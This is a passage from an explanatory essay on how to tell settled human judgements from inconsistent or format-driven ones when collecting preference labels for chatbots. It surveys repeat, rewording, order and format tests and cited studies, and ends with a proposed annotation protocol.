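Comparisons with a plain survey are also limited. The control groups in deliberative polls show that deliberation changes answers, but not which answers are better. Blair and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the same labels, and Lei and colleagues relied on participants' own comparisons with surveys they remembered. A more useful trial would randomly assign people whose answers conflict, as the annotator's do, either to a dialogue or to answer the same questions again after thinking alone for the same amount of time. Weeks later, both groups would judge new replies in both formats. If the dialogue group's choices and ratings agreed more often than the other group's, the company would know that the conversation had helped people reach a consistent view. It would still need to repeat the trial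 with a different chatbot to learn whether the view people reached depended on the chatbot.

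## How can a recorded view be told from a manufactured one?

A randomized trial of dialogue would take weeks, so most people who collect judgements will need quicker tests. Nearly all of these change something that shouldn't affect a settled view, such as the day, the wording or the response mode, and check whether the answer stays the same. Each test can detect only the failures caused by what it changes.

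### Asking the same person again

Asking the same question again after a delay detects careless answers and non-attitudes, since people who have no view have little reason to give the same answer twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people do four 50-item language tasks, such as judging whether a text was offensive, and repeat them two weeks later. People disagreed with each other on about 33% of answers and with their own earlier answers on about 26%. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier annotators, so ordinary material would probably give lower figures. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals answering inconsistently.

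The delay before asking again has to be long enough for people to forget their answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the delay, and in both, people became less consistent as it grew. Some of that decline could come from fading memory and some from real changes of mind. Asking on three or more occasions helps separate real change from random error, because random error lowers the correlation between answers even at the shortest delay, while real change lowers it further as time passes.

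A changed answer can also be a better one. This may have happened in Markiewicz and colleagues' *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either annotator's new scores matched their own old ones. Random carelessness would not produce this agreement, so both annotators had probably started to use the scale in a similar way.

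Some parts of a judgement may be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert read each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 on where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same function one step earlier or later, which an exact-match score counts as disagreement. The study covers only one reader, but unfamiliarity with the functions can't explain the result, because the expert had devised them.

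### Changing the wording or the order

Paraphrasing a question reveals answers that depend on its wording, but the results are hard to interpret without also repeating questions word for word. If people change 30% of their answers when the wording changes and 25% when it doesn't, the wording accounts for only a small part of the inconsistency. The direction of the changes matters too, since a new wording that moves most people the same way will shift the average.

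The test doesn't detect a misreading if people misread both versions in the same way. It can also count a sensible change of answer as an inconsistency if the versions differ in meaning, as "forbid" and "not allow" do.

Reversing the order of the replies detects habits that have nothing to do with their content. Someone who always clicks the reply on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict herself every time it is reversed. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order in their repeated pairs. This is efficient when answers stay the same, because a single repeat tests them against both the new order and the passage of time. When an answer changes, the researchers can't tell which of the two was responsible.

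Researchers can also randomize the order of the replies across annotators and count how often they pick each side. This detects a preference for one side that most annotators share, but if half favour the left and half the right, their preferences cancel out in the count. Neither version of the test detects a bias towards a feature of the reply itself, such as its length.

### How much of an answer belongs to the format?

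A second response mode detects answers that depend on how people have to respond. Comparing it with exact repeats shows how much of the difference is more than noise. Suppose many people evaluate the same policy with a rating and with a price, and do each twice. A simple model treats each answer as a sum:

answer = view shared by both formats + format effect + noise

The format effect here is whatever consistently makes a particular person answer higher or lower than others in one format. Two answers in the same format reflect both the person's view and the format effect, so their correlation gives the share of variation due to the two combined. Two answers in different formats have only the view in common, so their correlation gives the share due to the view alone. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives the share due to the format effect, and the remaining variation is noise.

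| | Steady answers | Erratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation when the same format is repeated | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Correlation across formats | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share of variation common to both formats | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Share that is stable but specific to the format | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Share that is noise | 0.20 | 0.65 |

A single steady answer is better than a single erratic one, but repetition helps erratic answers far more. If each person answered ten times in each format, the averages would correlate across formats at 0.61 in the steady case and 0.72 in the erratic one. A researcher with erratic answers should therefore collect more of them. When answers are steady, more data will mostly confirm the format effect, so it would be better to find out what each format requires people to do.

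A steady answer may still depend partly on how the question was asked. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) gives conventional standards of 0.8 for repeating a measure and 0.5 for comparing two measures of the same thing. Two measures could just meet both standards even if 30% of the variation in each was stable but specific to its format.

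The calculation assumes that answers in both formats vary equally and are equally reliable, that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on another, and that nobody's view changes in between. Memory can easily break these assumptions. If people remember their earlier ratings, and this raises the same-format correlation from 0.65 to 0.80, the true format effect is 0.15 and the noise 0.35. If people answer in both formats on the same day, a passing mood can affect both answers and be mistaken for a view that holds across formats. Researchers should therefore leave the same delay between formats as between repeats of the same format. They should also compare the averages, since a correlation doesn't change if a new format adds 15 points to everyone's answer.

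When two formats are not equally reliable, a standard correction estimates how well they would agree without noise:

corrected correlation = correlation across formats / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Zhu and colleagues asked people about gambles with an uncertain chance of winning $100, and 268 of them answered again at least nine days later. When people gave the sure amount they found as attractive as the gamble, their answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, compared with only 0.20 to 0.24 when they gave the known chance of winning they found equally attractive. On the same day, the two kinds of answer correlated at 0.05 to 0.17. Correcting for noise raises those same-day figures to between 0.14 and 0.51, so noise explains some of the disagreement, but the two formats are probably still not interchangeable.

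Averages alone would not have shown this inconsistency. For one type of gamble, the average chance that people judged equally attractive was 45.0% on the first occasion and 44.3% on the second, but individuals' answers on the two occasions correlated at only 0.20.

Attitudes to risk show the same problem on a larger scale. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures and data from 579,114 people in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated average reliability at 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, and at 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower, and correcting for unreliability raises 0.1 to only about 0.26. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

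Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different aspects of risk, such as an attitude and a behaviour. This is the main limit of using a second response format, because a disagreement doesn't show which answer is right or whether both formats measured the same thing. Two formats may also agree because they share a distortion.

### Questions with no answer, and permission not to answer

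Researchers can include items that give people nothing to judge, like the invented Public Affairs Act. Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical replies to check that annotators recognized them as identical. In a preference task, such pairs would identify anyone who reported a strong preference between two copies of the same text. They wouldn't identify people who read carefully but have no view on the real items. If the task forces a choice, picking one of two identical replies isn't a mistake.

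A "no view" option lets people say that they have no view, though tired or hurried people also use it to avoid work. It is more informative if it distinguishes between people's reasons for choosing it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends an option for items that cannot be annotated, which helps to separate unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information. An annotator might also think that two replies are equally good, which is a view and should have its own button. Offering these options to a random half of annotators would show how much the options change the results.

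### What people do later

A settled preference should help to predict behaviour. Someone who says she prefers short replies should be less likely to ask for more detail when she gets one. Unlike the other tests, this one doesn't compare stated answers with each other, so it can catch an answer that is consistent but unrelated to what the person wants. The students who gave reasons for choosing a poster, for example, were less happy with it weeks later.

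Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to people's views, because they act from habit, choose whatever is displayed most prominently, and lack the opportunity to do some of the things they want. Asking about their intentions may also slightly change what they do. Even for attitudes to risk, Bagaïni and colleagues found few studies of whether measures predict real outcomes.

AI developers often use a weaker version of the test, treating labels as good if a model can learn to predict them. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed did this. But a model can learn a format effect as easily as a preference, so accurate predictions show only that the labels follow a pattern, unless the developer also tests the model on something people did outside the labelling task.

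### Asking people to review their own answers

When someone's answers conflict, researchers can show her both and ask which she stands by. One answer may have been a mistake because she misread something. Or she may defend both, which suggests she was weighing different considerations each time.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed data from a blind version of this test. Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each label. Two months later, they judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. According to the fitted model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. The rate was about 2% for someone one standard deviation below the average and about 21% for someone one standard deviation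 above it.

The sentence being labelled made almost no difference to whether people later rejected their own labels, but it was the largest source of variation in whether a label departed from the consensus. This suggests that hard sentences account for much of the disagreement between people, but not for why some people later reject their own labels. The estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, and someone who rejects many of her own labels may be a harsh reviewer rather than a careless annotator.

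Blind review matters because people often accept and defend answers they never gave but believe are their own. Even a blind review can produce a new view instead of recovering an old one. For example, the student in 1968 could have made his prices consistent just by changing one of them. Researchers should let people keep both answers, and should ask again later to see whether any correction lasts.

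### Consistent for the wrong reason

Someone can pass most of these tests without having the view that researchers think they are measuring. An arbitrary starting number, like those in the noise experiment, may shift all of a person's prices but leave them in a sensible order. If people see the same number every time, or remember their first price, their answers will agree across days and formats. The variance calculation will then count the number's influence as part of the shared view. Repeating the questions alone won't reveal this influence, so researchers have to give different people different starting numbers at random and compare the groups.

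AI annotators show that labels can be reliable without being valid. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, models closely reproduced their own labels, but their typical agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54.

A similar problem arises when people understand the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues imagined two annotators who read "helpful" in different senses, and no consistency check would expose that difference. Psychologists look for such differences by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently even though they are alike on the quality being measured.

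Suppose two groups of annotators call the same share of replies helpful overall. For a warm reply with little information, 70% of the first group say "helpful" and 40% of the second do. For a blunt reply full of facts, the figures are reversed. This pattern suggests that the groups mean different things by "helpful", because a group that was only stricter would give fewer positive answers to both replies. Averaging their answers would therefore produce a score that fits neither meaning.

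Researchers need to separate strictness from interpretation, because a difference in strictness is fairly harmless if they know about it. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses a statistical model that estimates how strict each annotator is and adjusts for it. Under this model, a strict annotator and a lenient one should give different answers about the same comment, but each needs to interpret the questions consistently.

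*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested for differences in interpretation and found that annotators' patterns of answers to questions about hate speech varied with their age and personality. The result doesn't show what each group understood hate speech to be. The method also requires researchers to guess which groups might differ, and it can mislead them if the groups also interpret most of the items used to match people in different ways.

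Chew and colleagues propose a method that needs no such guess. Annotators judge one another's labels and explanations, and the researchers look for pairs who accept each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. For example, annotators who take "helpful" to mean "informative" should tend to endorse one another's reasoning.

Cognitive interviews can then show what the difference is. An interviewer asks a few people to put the question in their own words, say what they think its key terms mean, and talk through how they reached an answer. A dozen interviews would probably have exposed Roper's double negative before it reached a national sample. But a dozen interviews can't show how common a misreading is. People may also make up their reasons afterwards, so interviews are better evidence of how people understand a question than of why they chose an answer.

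### What dataset builders do now

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Seven of the ten measured agreement between annotators, and eight informally checked some of the labels. Very few had asked the same annotator to label the same items again, and one said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

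The interviews were too few to represent the field, but a much larger count supports the same conclusion. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported test-retest reliability, though many of the others collected no annotations and so had no need to. Even in the 56, the results were often hard to interpret, because fifteen papers did not give enough information to work out the delay between tests, and most of the rest repeated items in the same session, when people could still remember their answers.

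Agreement between annotators is easier to measure and to publish. Several people told Harvey and colleagues that they aimed for high agreement even though they knew it didn't make labels correct. One described a project on gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team struggled to agree on how to divide interrupted exchanges, so they labelled longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. This meant that three references to a woman's sexual behaviour in one exchange counted only once, although hearing them repeatedly might affect a jury more.

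Treating every disagreement as a mistake can also lead to the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble:

- an annotator doesn't follow the instructions
- the instructions are ambiguous
- the material lacks the information needed to answer
- the answer depends on personal values or beliefs
- the annotator is the wrong kind of judge, such as an AI model in a study of human preferences

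Retraining annotators helps when low agreement is their fault, but not when the instructions are ambiguous. Yet in one study, managers blamed the annotators for low agreement, rejected their work and refused to pay for it.

Harvey and colleagues suggest using test-retest results to tell ambiguous items from subjective ones. If people disagree with each other but give the same answers when asked again, they probably have different opinions. If their own answers also change, the item is probably unclear. This is plausible, but when Abercrombie and colleagues tested it, the patterns of agreement did not match how two researchers had sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. The two researchers often disagreed about the sorting, so the test may have been too weak to show a match. For now, a pattern of agreement can be a reason to look more closely at an item, but it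 can't establish whether the item is ambiguous or subjective.

### Watching people decide

How people read may also show when they are unsure. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies, with three people comparing each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred except under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what people read and in what order.

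People went back and forth between the two replies in about 18% of cases, more often when annotators disagreed about the pair. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. But rereading in general was more common when annotators agreed. People most often went back to the reply they eventually chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had nearly made. A company that treated all rereading as a sign of doubt would therefore flag some of its more dependable answers.

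Someone who goes back and forth is plausibly undecided, but they may be looking for any reason to choose, or they may see strong reasons on both sides. The study also compared different people, and no one judged the same pair twice, so it can't show whether those who went back and forth would have changed their answers. Reading through a small moving window may also have changed how people read. Such records are most useful for deciding which pairs to ask about again.

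### A small protocol for a new dataset

Suppose a company wants 20,000 comparisons of chatbot replies from 200 annotators, or 100 each. Before starting, it should interview about a dozen people to find out what they take words like "helpful" to mean. Two weeks after the main task, each annotator would judge eight of their pairs again:

- two exactly as before
- two with the replies in the opposite order
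- two with the instructions reworded
- two with a separate score for each reply

This adds about a tenth to the work and gives 400 repeats for each test. If people make the same choice about 70% of the time, 400 repeats would estimate that rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are not independent. Some annotators should score the same replies again after another two weeks, or the company won't be able to tell a format effect from an unreliable scale.

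The repeated pairs should include a random sample, to measure how stable the whole dataset is, and a separate set on contested subjects. Otherwise, stable answers on greetings and simple factual questions could hide instability on contested subjects, where it matters most. The main task should also include a few identical pairs and offer "equally good" and "cannot judge" buttons to a random half of annotators.

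The company should publish every individual answer with an anonymous code for the annotator, the date, the exact wording, the order and the response mode. It should report repeat rates and average shifts separately for each test and subject. It should also report how many people came back, since those who return may be more careful than those who don't. Only 16 of the 30 people who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task completed both rounds of all four tasks.

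If rewording the instructions changes the average, or interviews show that people understand a word differently, the company should revise the question and collect those answers again. If choices and scores are each stable but conflict, it should first decide which format is closer to how people will use the chatbot.

If individual answers vary but the average stays the same, and people can give good reasons for both answers, the company should keep that uncertainty in the training data. If someone picks reply A three times out of four, the data can record 0.75 instead of a win for A.

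An answer that conflicts with another should be discarded only if there is other evidence against it, such as when the annotator reports a wrong click, answers faster than anyone could read, or repeatedly claims strong preferences between identical replies. Removing every inconsistent answer would leave mostly easy cases in the dataset. The company should publish the discarded answers too, and report whether leaving them out changes the result.
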